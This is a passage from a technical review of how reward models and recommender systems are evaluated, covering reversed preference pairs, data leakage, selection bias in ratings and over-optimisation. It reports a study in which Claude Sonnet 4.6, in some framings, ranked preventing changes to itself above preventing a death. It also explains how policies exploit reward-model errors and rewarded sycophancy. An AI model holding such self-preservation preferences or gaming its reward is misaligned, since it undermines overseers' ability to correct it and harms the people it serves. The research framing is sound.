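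| Model | Selection: chose the preference when it applied | Selection: chose it when it didn't | Selection: pair success | Writing: used it in both situations | Writing: pair success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 | 11.5 | 66.4 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0 | 18.3 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 10.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1 | 18.4 | 58.4 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 14.7 | 57.9 | 71.0 | 17.9 |
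| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9 | 22.9 | 57.9 | 75.1 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4 | 23.0 | 55.2 | 81.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6 | 20.3 | 54.1 | 81.2 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1 | 57.4 | 23.6 | 92.0 | 3.6 |

Seven of the eight models clearly used the situation when choosing a reply. A model that ignores the situation could match Grok 4.6's pair success, although Grok 4.6 did choose the reply that followed the preference less often when the preference didn't apply. The models did far worse when writing their own replies. Even on pairs where a model had chosen suitable replies in both situations, it relied on the preference in both of the replies it wrote 72% to 92% of the time.

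The two tracks have different scoring rules, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. The writing track has a strict rule: any implicit reliance on the preference counts as using it. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. In one case, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee and has just enough credit for a self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply recommending ordinary drip coffee, but when it wrote its own answer, it advised skipping the urn, buying a pastry and walking to a better café later. The judge counted this as a failure because the answer avoided the constraint, but a user who really drinks only hand-poured coffee might welcome the advice.

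*PairPref* also withheld each part of the context. Without the situation, the five models tested in the selection track chose the preference-following reply about equally often in both halves of a pair, as they should. Without the memories, they still chose it in 30% to 40% of the situations where the preference applied and only 2% to 3% of those where it didn't. That gap is more than half as large as the gap with memories. Models can therefore earn much of the selection score without knowing anything about the user, by using common sense about the situation, such as not ordering very spicy food for someone who can't stop hiccuping.

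A stricter prompt included an explanation that a preference can be true without applying to the present request. In the selection track, this cut Claude Opus 5's misuse of preferences from 11.5% to 3.6%, but its appropriate use also fell, from 76.4% to 67.6%, so the difference between the two hardly changed. That difference grew most for Grok 4.6, from 18 to 31 points. Among the five models with results for written answers, pair success rose from 17.9% to 26.8% for GPT-6 Astra, from 5.7% to 10.3% for GLM-5.3 and from 18.3% to 20.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell slightly for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

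Asking a model only whether the preference applied worked better. A classifier that saw the situation but didn't write a response marked the preference as applicable in 88% of the situations where it applied and 25% of those where it didn't. This separation was about as good as the best models achieved in selection. The classifier also marked the preference as relevant to both situations in 99% of pairs, which is further evidence that picking memories by relevance can't solve the problem.

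The cases are synthetic, and some are flawed. Two annotators checked 200 pairs after the researchers revised the situations in 107 of them. Both confirmed the intended labels for 180 pairs, and for 16 of the revised pairs they agreed that the labels should be reversed. In 21.5% of the situations where the preference was meant to apply, at least one annotator didn't accept the reply that the test counts as correct. The models chose that reply 71% to 79% of the time, so part of their apparent failure to use a suitable preference may come from poor replies in the test. Nobody checked the AI judge's verdicts on written answers against human ones.

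The written results also leave out pairs in which either answer was hedged, for example by recommending one dish for eating alone and another for sharing. Hedged answers and invalid outputs together removed 6% to 18% of each model's pairs. These exclusions can't explain the low scores, because even if every missing pair counted as a success, the best model would succeed on only about 29% of pairs.

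*PairPref* tested assistants, but its selection track is close to what a reward model does. By inference, a developer could score the same two answers in both situations and count a pair as right only if the score gap changes sign:

r(x, c₁, a) > r(x, c₁, b) and r(x, c₂, a) < r(x, c₂, b)

Here x is the request, a and b are the answers, and c₁ and c₂ are the situations. A reward model that passes this test can improve a policy's choice among the answers it writes, but best-of-N can't help if all N answers follow the preference.

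### Three-quarters right without the profile

*Personalized RewardBench*, from April 2026, does test reward models, but without reversed pairs. It uses 2,830 questions from the LaMP-QA dataset, each from a different user. Each question comes with the user's earlier posts and a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers of up to 100 words to each question. It was instructed to cover the listed points in the chosen answer and avoid them in the rejected one, so the rejected answer should be good advice for somebody else.

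Five annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5. On the user's own points, the chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5, depending on the subject area. The chosen answers also scored higher on general qualities such as helpfulness, where they averaged 4.9 to 5.0 and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6, although the researchers say that the answers differ only in how well they suit the user.

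Most of the reward models were tested without the profile, because they were trained only on questions and answers. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 72.4% of the time on arts and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society and culture. When given both the profile and the true list of points, it scored 98% to 99%.

A model that knows nothing about the user should score 50% if only the user's tastes separate the answers. Suppose a share s of the pairs can be decided on general grounds, and the model guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

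s + (1 − s)/2

An accuracy of 76% gives s = 0.52, so roughly half of the pairs may not require any knowledge of the user.

The researchers reply that personal wishes and general standards overlap in real life, but only to a limited extent. In one of their examples, a bored doctoral student asks whether to tell the supervisor. One of the student's points is communication with the supervisor, which good professional manners would also suggest. The researchers attribute the gap of more than 20 points between the best model and the one given the true list to preferences that are genuinely personal.

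The explanation is plausible, but the example shows a problem with how the pairs were built. The rejected answer had to avoid communication with the supervisor, so it advises changing the focus of the research and never says whether to tell the supervisor. Anyone could reject it for not answering the question. The 98% to 99% figures also came from a model that saw the points used to write the answers. They show that the answers were written as instructed, but not that a model could work out those points from the user's earlier posts. The 20-point gap is therefore an upper limit on what the profile could add.

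To check whether style gave away the right answer, the researchers trained simple classifiers on features such as sentence length and how often words like "the" and "of" appear. These classifiers were 61% to 65% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a fairly large signal for classifiers that can't see what an answer is about, though the researchers present it as evidence against a shortcut. Their stronger evidence is that rewording all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 percentage points, so those models probably weren't relying on wording.

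Adding the user's raw posts to the input generally lowered accuracy, so the researchers trained another model, the planner, to turn the question and the posts into a list of points the user would probably want. Given this list instead of the raw posts, the reward models regained their original accuracy and often exceeded it. This fits the idea that a reward model can apply a stated criterion more easily than it can infer one from a user's history.

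Fine-tuning reward models on data with user descriptions gave mixed results across five methods and three subject areas. Adding these descriptions raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations with an 8-billion-parameter model, but in only 5 with a 3-billion-parameter model.

The planner's success doesn't prove that the profile supplied the useful information, because the planner also receives the question. "Should I tell my supervisor?" suggests covering communication no matter who asks. Shuffling the profiles would separate the two explanations, because if the planner did equally well with a stranger's posts, the improvement would come from planning from the question. A reversed version of the benchmark would need two users who ask the same question but want different points covered, so that each answer is right for one of them.

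The researchers also tested whether a high score on their benchmark predicts useful rewards. They used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and then to train the language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A judge scored the results against the users' points. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two older personalised benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

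With six models, these correlations are weak evidence. A random ordering would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The researchers stress that each model's accuracy is precise to about three points because it comes from hundreds of comparisons, but this doesn't increase the number of models. The benchmark was a poor predictor for the smallest InternLM2 model, which had the lowest benchmark accuracy of the six in every subject area but came second in both practical tests.

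Another of their measures, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, is much higher, at 0.92 to 0.93. But the benchmark ranked the best model first, which with six models is enough for two-thirds of the maximum score. The judge also used the same users' points that defined the benchmark's correct answers, which favours this benchmark over its rivals.

### A bare prompt is also a context

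*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) found that a bare prompt behaves like one more context, so withholding the context may not show what a model does without one. The study collected more than 1.2 million choices from five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth, neutral condition, they got only the question.

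In one experiment, five models compared 15 countries under five conditions on six traits, such as which has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested every pair of conditions for a difference, and 37% of these 300 tests were significant. For Llama 3.3 70B alone, the share was also 37%, compared with 10% when the researchers reworded the prompt and 5% when they changed the randomness of the model's output. When given only the question, all five models ranked countries of the Global North higher than they did on average across the five conditions.

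A second experiment compared 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or shutting down an AI system. The overall order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between conditions, but some rankings changed with the condition. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to the AI itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none when asked the bare question. A test that used only the bare question would not have revealed this difference. This neutral condition was also the second most unusual of the five, after Reddit, so its results can't be treated as an average of the others.

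These were language models expressing their own choices after up to 768 tokens of reasoning, not reward models scoring answers. Trhlik and colleagues also can't tell whether the models' preferences changed or only their predictions of what the user expected. Either would cause the same difficulty for testing, because a model may assume a situation when none is stated.

In *PairPref*, models chose the preference-following reply 83% to 90% of the time with the situation removed, but the same models chose it only 71% to 79% of the time with a situation in which the preference applied. The version without a situation therefore encouraged the use of the preference more than either situation did, so it was not a neutral midpoint.

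The result of withholding context can depend on which situations the test contains. Suppose that, without context, a reward model assumes that questions about armed robbery come from lawyers. If the test consists mostly of legal requests, removing the context hardly lowers the model's accuracy, and the developer may conclude that the model doesn't need it. If the test consists mostly of requests from workshops, the same model looks almost completely dependent on context.

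Using several versions of the bare prompt makes such an assumption easier to notice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's protocol includes "Please respond.", "Write something." and an empty prompt, though they acknowledge that replacing the real prompt may give the reward model unfamiliar input. A developer could also fill in the missing context with a range of plausible contexts and average the results, which would at least make the assumed situations explicit.

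Reversed pairs avoid most of this problem because they don't need a neutral baseline. A model that ignores the stated situation gets one half of each pair right and the other wrong, whichever situation it assumes. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on the pair score is at most about 7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a model that gets 60% of pairs right from one limited to 25%. The developer still needs people to confirm that the preference reverses in each pair. If it doesn't in a tenth of them, a perfect reward model would score only 90%.

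## Errors from data splits, missing data and weak baselines

Even a well-designed test can favour the wrong model if the test data overlap with the training data, if the recorded preferences are unrepresentative, or if the researchers tuned their own model more carefully than the models they compared it with. Recommender researchers made these mistakes for years, and several studies have measured their effects. The parallels with reward models below are inferences, except where a study of reward models supports them.

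### Training on the future

A recommender predicts what people will choose next from what they and others have chosen so far. Researchers usually test it on old data by hiding some of the choices. In the popular leave-one-out split, they hide the last thing each user chose and train on everything else.

Testing a recommender on each user's last choice can leak information from the future, because the training data excludes that user's later choices but includes other people's. Suppose Ana's last recorded choice was in 2015, Ben rated films from 2010 to 2020, and Carla joined in 2018. Ben shares old films with Ana and new ones with Carla, so collaborative filtering links Ana to Carla and may recommend a film from 2019 for Ana to watch in 2015.

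Earlier papers, including a 2014 survey of time-aware recommenders by Campos, Díez and Cantador, had mentioned data leakage. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured its effects. Ji, Sun and colleagues took ten years of data on films, Yelp businesses, and music and electronics sold on Amazon, and tested four common recommenders on users whose last choice fell in year 5. They first trained each recommender on years 1 to 5, then added one later year at a time, keeping the test cases the same.

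With all ten years in training, 8% of the Yelp recommendations from one model, NeuMF, were for businesses that had no ratings yet at the time of the test case. On the film data, no model made more than 2% of these impossible recommendations. Compared with training without the later years, NeuMF had both the largest fall in accuracy, 38% on electronics, and the largest rise, 90% on music. Leakage can lower accuracy because the model may recommend items that don't exist yet, which can never be the right answer.

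The ranking of the models changed too. On electronics, the SASRec model came last of the four when training stopped at year 5 and second when it ran to year 10. Some of this change is probably noise, since the electronics test had only 652 cases. Ji and colleagues also chose new settings for each run. In a separate check they kept the settings fixed, and the recommendations still changed more than random variation in training could explain. Even the runs that stopped at year 5 included some future data, because a test case from January of that year could draw on other users' choices from the following December.

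### A cutoff date is not enough

The obvious remedy is to set a single cutoff date for all users, train on data from before it and test on data from after it. The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes this as the closest approximation to real use. Ji and colleagues warn that a short test period contains too few cases, while tastes and available items can change during a long one. They propose going through the data in date order, repeatedly updating the model and testing it only on what comes next. Many recommenders can't do this because they train on the whole dataset at once.

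Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Split*, checked how much the choice of data split matters for recommenders that predict a user's next item. In their reference test, a model predicts each choice after the cutoff in turn, using all of that user's earlier choices. They trained three kinds of model with many different settings on eight datasets, then compared how the reference test and other tests ranked the trained models. The table shows the average Kendall rank correlation with the reference test.

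| What the model has to predict | Other users' later choices in training? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A random choice after the cutoff | No | 0.91 |
| The user's last choice after the cutoff | No | 0.83 |
| The user's last choice, with no cutoff (leave-one-out) | Yes | 0.71 |
| The user's first choice after the cutoff | No | 0.62 |
| All the user's choices after the cutoff, as one set | No | 0.43 |

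Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.71 means that leave-one-out puts about one pair of models in seven in the wrong order. The two worst tests in the table have no leakage, but they don't test typical next choices. One tests predictions of a whole set of later choices, which is a different task from predicting the next one. The other tests predictions of the first choice after the cutoff, which tends to start a new session because the cutoff often falls while the user is away. On data from a music service, this choice came a median of four days after the user's previous one, compared with 14 seconds for choices in general.

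Leave-one-out did better when Gusak and colleagues compared only the best version of each model, giving a ranking close to the reference. Leakage may therefore matter less for choosing between types of model than for choosing between similar settings. Despite the criticism, 77% of 75 papers on such recommenders from 2022 to 2024 still used some form of leave-one-out.

### Prompts and raters on both sides of the split

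A reward model's test data can overlap with its training data through shared prompts, answers or raters. If a dataset has 1,000 prompts with ten comparisons each, and a developer holds out a random tenth of the comparisons, nearly every prompt in the test set will also appear in training. The reward model can then score well by memorizing which answers won in training.

Test comparisons copied from the training data can greatly inflate the score of a model that memorises easily. The model in *Using Context Is Not Enough* got 97% on its training data and 53% on new comparisons. If a quarter of the test comparisons had been copies from training, it would have scored about 64% (0.25 × 97 + 0.75 × 53) and appeared to have learned something useful.

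The remedy is to hold out whole groups. Holding out prompts tests the model on new requests, and holding out raters tests it on new people. Testing it on a new situation requires holding out every comparison from that situation, including those that paraphrase its description. Both halves of a reversed pair should also go in the same set, since otherwise a model could learn in training which answer suits the lawyer and guess that the other suits the teenagers. But a product that serves returning users should predict their preferences well, and testing that ability requires having the same people in both the training and test sets.

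Reward-model benchmarks can also leak by sharing prompts with the tests that developers later use on the finished language model. A reward model's benchmark score may then predict the language model's score partly because both tests contain the same questions. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *RewardBench 2*. About 70% of their 1,865 prompts were unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, and they made sure that none of the prompts overlapped with 20 widely used evaluations.

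Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on this benchmark than on its predecessor, RewardBench. The new benchmark is also harder, so leakage does not explain the whole drop. Most of its questions have one right answer and three wrong ones, while RewardBench's have one of each. A model that picks the right answer in 90% of pairs would pick it from four options only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent.

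There is some evidence that developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark. Malik and colleagues suggest such tuning as a possible reason why scores on the two benchmarks agreed less for other developers' reward models than for those they trained themselves. A year earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used to train a language model.

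### Ratings that people choose to give

Even a perfect data split can't correct for recorded preferences that misrepresent the unrecorded ones. Most people watch films they expect to like, so a film gets few ratings from people who would hate it. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because the chance that a rating is missing depends on what the rating would have been.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, using 2006 data from Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service. They asked users to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000 and compared these ratings with the ones the same users had given by choice. The main analysis covered 5,400 people who had already rated at least ten songs.

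Ratings of four and five stars were several times rarer for the random songs. About 1,700 ratings covered a song that the same person had rated before, and the old and new ratings agreed well, so changed opinions don't explain the gap. Part of it came from the radio, which played more of what users said they liked. But users also chose what to rate. About 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

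Bias in the voluntary ratings affects testing as well as training. If researchers hold out some of these ratings for testing, the test data has the same bias as the training data, so the test can't reveal it. Marlin and colleagues therefore trained on the voluntary ratings and tested on the random ones. A recommender that explicitly modelled how ratings went missing did significantly better on this test than one that didn't.

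### Counting rare records more heavily

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, borrowed another remedy from medical statistics. They start with the propensity P, the probability that a given rating appears in the data. An ordinary test averages a model's errors over the recorded ratings. Inverse propensity scoring divides each error by its propensity first:

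estimate = (1/N) · Σ error / P, summing over the recorded ratings

N is the number of cells in the table, including the empty ones. Each cell adds error/P with probability P and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds its true error.

Suppose people like 100 films, each with a 50% chance of being rated, and dislike another 100, each with a 5% chance. A recommender predicts ratings for the first group perfectly and is off by two stars on the second, so its true average error is 1.0 star. The data will typically contain ratings for 50 liked films and 5 disliked ones. The ordinary average error is then 10/55, or 0.18 stars. The weighted estimate, which divides each error by the film's chance of being rated, is (5 × 2/0.05)/200 = 1.0 star.

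The weighted estimate depends heavily on a few records. If there had happened to be six disliked films instead of five, the estimate would have been 1.2. A common refinement divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which gives 1.09 in that case. The refinement introduces a small bias but usually makes the estimate more stable.

Schnabel and colleagues tested inverse propensity scoring on a complete table of film ratings, partly synthetic, of which they revealed about 5%. One flawed recommender predicted five stars for some ratings that were actually one star, and another did so for the same number of four-star ratings. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. The ordinary test gave 0.011 and 0.173, so it ranked the worse recommender first, because one-star ratings rarely appeared in the revealed data. Inverse propensity scoring recovered both true values to three decimal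 places on average. However, the researchers knew the propensities in this experiment, whereas with real data they have to be estimated. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of rating that never appear in the data.

### A log with too few experts

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between answers. Suppose raters prefer the shorter answer in 80% of casual requests and 30% of expert ones. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the overall rate is 55%, but in a log where 90% of requests are casual, it is 75% (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30).

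To correct this, the developer weights each comparison by its situation's intended share divided by that situation's share in the log. A casual comparison gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and an expert one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted average is 55% again, but it now depends mostly on a few expert comparisons. The table shows the effect for logs of 1,000 comparisons.

| Casual share of the log | Expert comparisons | Weight of each | Unweighted rate | Weighted rate | Standard error after weighting |
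|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1 | 55% | 55% | 1.4 points |
| 90% | 100 | 5 | 75% | 55% | 2.4 points |
| 99% | 10 | 50 | 79.5% | 55% | 7.3 points |

After weighting, the log with 90% casual requests provides only as much information as about 325 comparisons from a balanced log. Collecting another 100 expert comparisons would help far more than another 1,000 casual ones.

Equal shares of casual and expert requests may not match a product's real use. If 90% of its real requests are casual, 75% is the right average for that product. A developer might still prefer equal shares in a test, so that a reward model can't get a good score while doing badly on experts' requests.

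Weighting matters less for training a reward model that takes the situation as input, because such a model can learn the 80% and 30% rates separately from any of these logs, though it will learn the expert rate less precisely. A model without that input has to learn a single rate, which depends on the log's mix of requests.

Weighting by situation also assumes that the recorded comparisons are typical of their situation, and the radio study is a reason to doubt that. Suppose experts who prefer the short answer are twice as likely to leave feedback as other experts, perhaps because long answers annoy them. In the log, experts will then prefer the short answer 46% of the time instead of 30%, and the weighted average will be 63% instead of 55%. To detect this, a developer could do what Marlin and colleagues did and ask for preferences on a random sample of requests.

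### Features that preference data reward by accident

A reward model can learn the wrong reason for a preference even from representative data. If good answers often contain lists, it may learn to reward lists. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness.

In 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers had used to train many leading open reward models, raters chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had it. When only one answer used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These imbalances are fairly small, but a model can exploit them.

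To measure the effect of each feature separately, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the results to remove it. Both versions had been rewritten, so ideally they differed only in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and vagueness. On average, the exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive one with a strong reward model's preferences (+0.36).

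A reward model's strong preference for a feature isn't necessarily a mistake. The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, the most lopsided result mentioned, but people liked lists about as much, so the models' disagreement with people on this feature was only 12.6%.

To correct the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons where neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and added the resulting pairs to the training data. This cut disagreement with people by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It raised disagreement by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for sycophancy, because the reward models hadn't overvalued those features before and training on the new pairs overcorrected. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so that benchmark alone would not have shown a developer the bias or its correction.

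This remedy is too blunt for reward models that depend on the situation. Pairs in which jargon always loses teach the model that jargon is bad, but a lawyer may want the exact legal term that would confuse a class of teenagers. The judges for four of the five features, including jargon, were online workers who hadn't asked the questions, so specialists may not share their dislike of technical language. A developer could instead create separate pairs for each situation and let raters who know that situation decide which version wins.

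### Rivals that nobody tuned

A new method can also look good because the older methods it is compared with are weak. Gusak and colleagues cite a finding by Ferrari Dacrema and co-authors that only a small fraction of newly proposed recommenders consistently beat rigorously tuned older ones.

A new method can appear better than an old one just because researchers tuned it more. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of each varies across settings with a standard deviation of 1 point. Researchers who try 20 settings for their own method and one for the old method can expect theirs to score about 1.9 points higher. The better settings may be a real improvement, but the gap is not evidence that the new method is better.

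Less visible choices can matter even more. After picking the best settings, a developer can retrain the model on all the available data, including the part set aside for choosing them. Gusak and colleagues found that this raised one model's score on a dataset of beauty products from 0.022 to 0.040, an increase of 82%. They add that academic papers often skip this step or don't report it. Few new methods improve on old ones by that much, so a comparison in which only one model was retrained would not show which method is better.

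Even a baseline with nothing to tune can be unfairly weak. The simplest recommender suggests the most popular items, and Ji and colleagues argue that many studies test it unrealistically. If it counts ratings over ten years, it may recommend a restaurant that was last popular eight years ago. Counting only recent ratings would make it a much stronger baseline.

Reward models have the same problem because their accuracy depends on many things besides the method. Malik and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models with different settings, training data and starting models. Developers usually train for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting, but 8 of the best 18 models were trained for two. Training on two datasets together beat training on either one alone, whatever the starting model. On mathematics, reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat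 some built on Llama models with 70 billion.

A paper could therefore attribute a gain to "adding context" when it came from a better starting model or a second pass through the data. A fair baseline is a reward model with the same starting point, training comparisons and amount of tuning, but without the context. The test should also use plenty of data, since an advantage can shrink as the data grow, as *LoRe*'s did on the Reddit summaries. Another useful baseline is a current language model with the situation included in its prompt, because it takes little work to set up and a specialised method ought to beat it.

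### Ranking against a small sample

The last fault is in how researchers test whether a recommender puts the right item near the top. They should rank that item against the whole catalogue, but this takes a lot of computation, so many rank it against a random sample of other items instead. Ji and colleagues cite work by Krichene and Rendle showing that sampling can give results inconsistent with the full ranking.

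An invented example shows how the order can reverse. A catalogue contains 10,000 wrong items and one right one, and a hit means the right item ranks in the top ten. Recommender A ranks the right item 5th for 20% of users and about 5,000th for the rest. Recommender B always ranks it 100th.

| Wrong items in the test | Hits for A | Hits for B |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 20% | 0% |
| Random 1,000 | 20% | a little under 50% |
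| Random 100 | 20% | almost 100% |

B always ranks 99 wrong items above the right one, but a sample of 100 contains only about one of them, so the right item easily makes the sample's top ten. B therefore scores well for being roughly right about everybody, although no user would ever see the right item in a list of ten. More test users wouldn't help, because the sampling changes what the test measures. Ji et al. and Gusak et al. both avoided the problem by ranking every available item.

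That remedy isn't available for reward models, because there is no catalogue of possible answers. Every test of a reward model uses a sample, often just one wrong answer per prompt, while best-of-N may search through dozens. Suppose reward model C scores one rare kind of bad answer above everything else, and that kind makes up 1% of what the policy writes. Reward model D gets the situation wrong in 5% of prompts, and in those it scores every wrong answer above the right one. With one wrong answer per prompt, C ranks the right answer first 99% of the time and D 95%. With 99 wrong answers, D still does so 95% of the time, but C does so only 37% of the time (0.99⁹⁹), because the 99 will probably include at least one of the kind it overrates.

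A test with few answers can still be useful. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models' scores on their benchmark, where most questions offer four answers, with how well each model picked the best of 16 answers on seven other tests. The correlation was 0.87. This is good evidence that the benchmark predicts how well a reward model chooses among 16 answers from an ordinary language model, but the example of C and D suggests that a developer who plans to search through hundreds of answers should also test the reward model with hundreds.

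## What happens when predicted preferences are optimised

A high test score shows that a model can predict what people prefer. But developers build these models to guide decisions, and a test on old data can't measure the effects of those decisions. A recommender's suggestions influence what people buy, and those purchases become its next training data. Optimising against a reward model adds a further danger, because the policy can write new answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

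### Live trials with customers

Researchers have tested most context-aware recommenders only on previously collected data. For *The Effect of Context-Aware Recommendations on Customer Purchasing Behavior and Trust*, Gorgoglione, Panniello and Tuzhilin (2011) ran live experiments with customers of a large Italian retailer. They compared context-aware recommendations with random ones and content-based ones, which match products to a customer's past tastes and ignore the context. The context-aware system did best on accuracy, trust and economic measures in most settings.

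*In CARS We Trust* (Gorgoglione, Panniello and Tuzhilin) describes a nine-week experiment of this kind. A European comics publisher emailed ten recommended comics a week to 360 customers. Context-aware recommendations went to 180 customers, who first said whether they were shopping for themselves or for a gift, or what mood they were in. Another 90 received content-based recommendations, and 90 received random ones. The context-aware system used the same content-based method with pre-filtering added. The table compares each customer's average monthly purchases during the experiment with their average over the 20 months before it.

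| | Context-aware | Content-based | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | €1.95 to €2.50 (+28%) | €2.03 to €2.38 (+17%) | €0.91 to €0.94 (+4%) |
| Items bought | 0.37 to 0.34 (−8%) | 0.33 to 0.45 (+37%) | 0.15 to 0.10 (−32%) |

Customers in the context-aware group spent more because they bought more expensive items. Their spending rose by only €0.20 a month more than the content-based group's, and a few people could account for the difference, since just 39 of the 180 customers had bought anything before the experiment. Customers bought very few of the recommended comics, so the figures cover all their purchases, not just the recommended ones.

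Accuracy alone did not predict how much people spent. In the statistical model, accuracy and variety predicted trust, and trust predicted purchases. The working paper claims only a correlation, but the published version, *In CARSs we trust* (Panniello, Gorgoglione and Tuzhilin, 2016), concludes that context improves sales through accuracy, variety and trust. The survey at the end of the experiment makes that hard to accept. Agreement with "I trust the personalized newsletter" averaged 3.5 out of 5 in the random group, 3.2 in the context-aware group and 3.0 in the content-based group. Across all seven questions about trust, the random and context-aware groups tied at about 3.4, yet spending hardly rose in the random group.

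So the live evidence favours using context, but it is weak, and it doesn't explain how better predictions lead to better results.

### Recommenders that learn from their own influence

Nine weeks is too short to show what happens when a recommender repeatedly trains on choices it has influenced. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied this by simulation, which let them set people's true preferences and keep them fixed. They simulated 100 users and six kinds of recommender, including one that recommended at random and an ideal one that knew each user's true preferences. Ten new items appeared in each round, and each user chose the item with the highest value of

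n^(−0.8) × P

Here n is the item's place in the recommended list and P is how much the user expects to enjoy it. For an item in tenth place, n^(−0.8) is 0.16, so the user will choose it over the item in first place only if they expect to enjoy it more than six times as much. The order of the list therefore changes what people choose even though their tastes stay the same.

Some of the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds, while others retrained in every round after the tenth, using all the choices so far. The feedback loop made users' behaviour more alike without making them better off, and more cycles of training strengthened the effect. Users who got less enjoyment than others tended to be those whose behaviour had moved closest to everyone else's, which suggests that the loop led some people to choices that didn't suit them.

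Recommenders can make users' behaviour more alike even without a feedback loop. In one of the simulations in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a recommender that learned from randomly chosen pairs of users and items made behaviour more alike than one that learned from its own recommendations did.

The feedback loop also affects testing. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes an earlier study that used data from randomised recommendations as a check. The study found that new models trained or evaluated on a deployed system's feedback correlated strongly with that system. A new recommender can therefore look good just because it resembles the old one.

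Chaney and colleagues assumed that a person's enjoyment of an item hardly varies with mood or other circumstances. If it does vary, the system might serve people poorly in rare situations, as it does users with unusual tastes, because it would keep offering what suits the common situations. A reward model could have the same problem if its raters see only casual answers. The developer could prevent this by also showing them some answers that the current policy would rarely write. The claims about rare situations and reward models are inferences from the simulation.

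### How a policy finds the errors

Even without a feedback loop, choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to select answers the reward model has overrated. Suppose a policy writes 16 answers of equal true quality, so their scores differ only by random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of the 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. In a situation with plenty of training data, the errors might have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the highest-scoring answer would appear 0.35 points better than average even though it is no better than the others. In a rare situation, with a standard deviation of 1.0, it would appear 1.77 points better.

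This does no harm while the answers are equally good, since any of them would do. Now suppose their true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 1 and no relation to the errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of s, the expected gains from choosing the best of 16 are

gain in score = 1.77 × √(1 + s²)

real gain = 1.77 / √(1 + s²)

| Situation | Standard deviation of errors | Gain in score | Real gain |
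|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 0.2 | 1.80 | 1.73 |
| Rare | 1.0 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

A developer who looked only at the scores would think the policy had improved most in the rare situation, where it actually improved least.

If the errors in the scores are purely random, searching through more answers still improves quality, but by less than the scores increase. Errors that follow a pattern, such as higher scores for long answers, are more dangerous. Training is then riskier than best-of-N, because the policy can learn the pattern and apply it to every request.

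The usual penalty for moving away from the original model limits this, but a single penalty for all situations protects the rare ones least. With β at 0.5, a false lead of 0.2 points multiplies an answer's odds by 1.5, while a false lead of 1 point multiplies them by 7.4. Raising β to 2.5 in the rare situation would reduce the second figure to 1.5, but it would also shrink the effect of real differences in quality, so answers there would improve less.

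### A judge that passed its tests and failed in training

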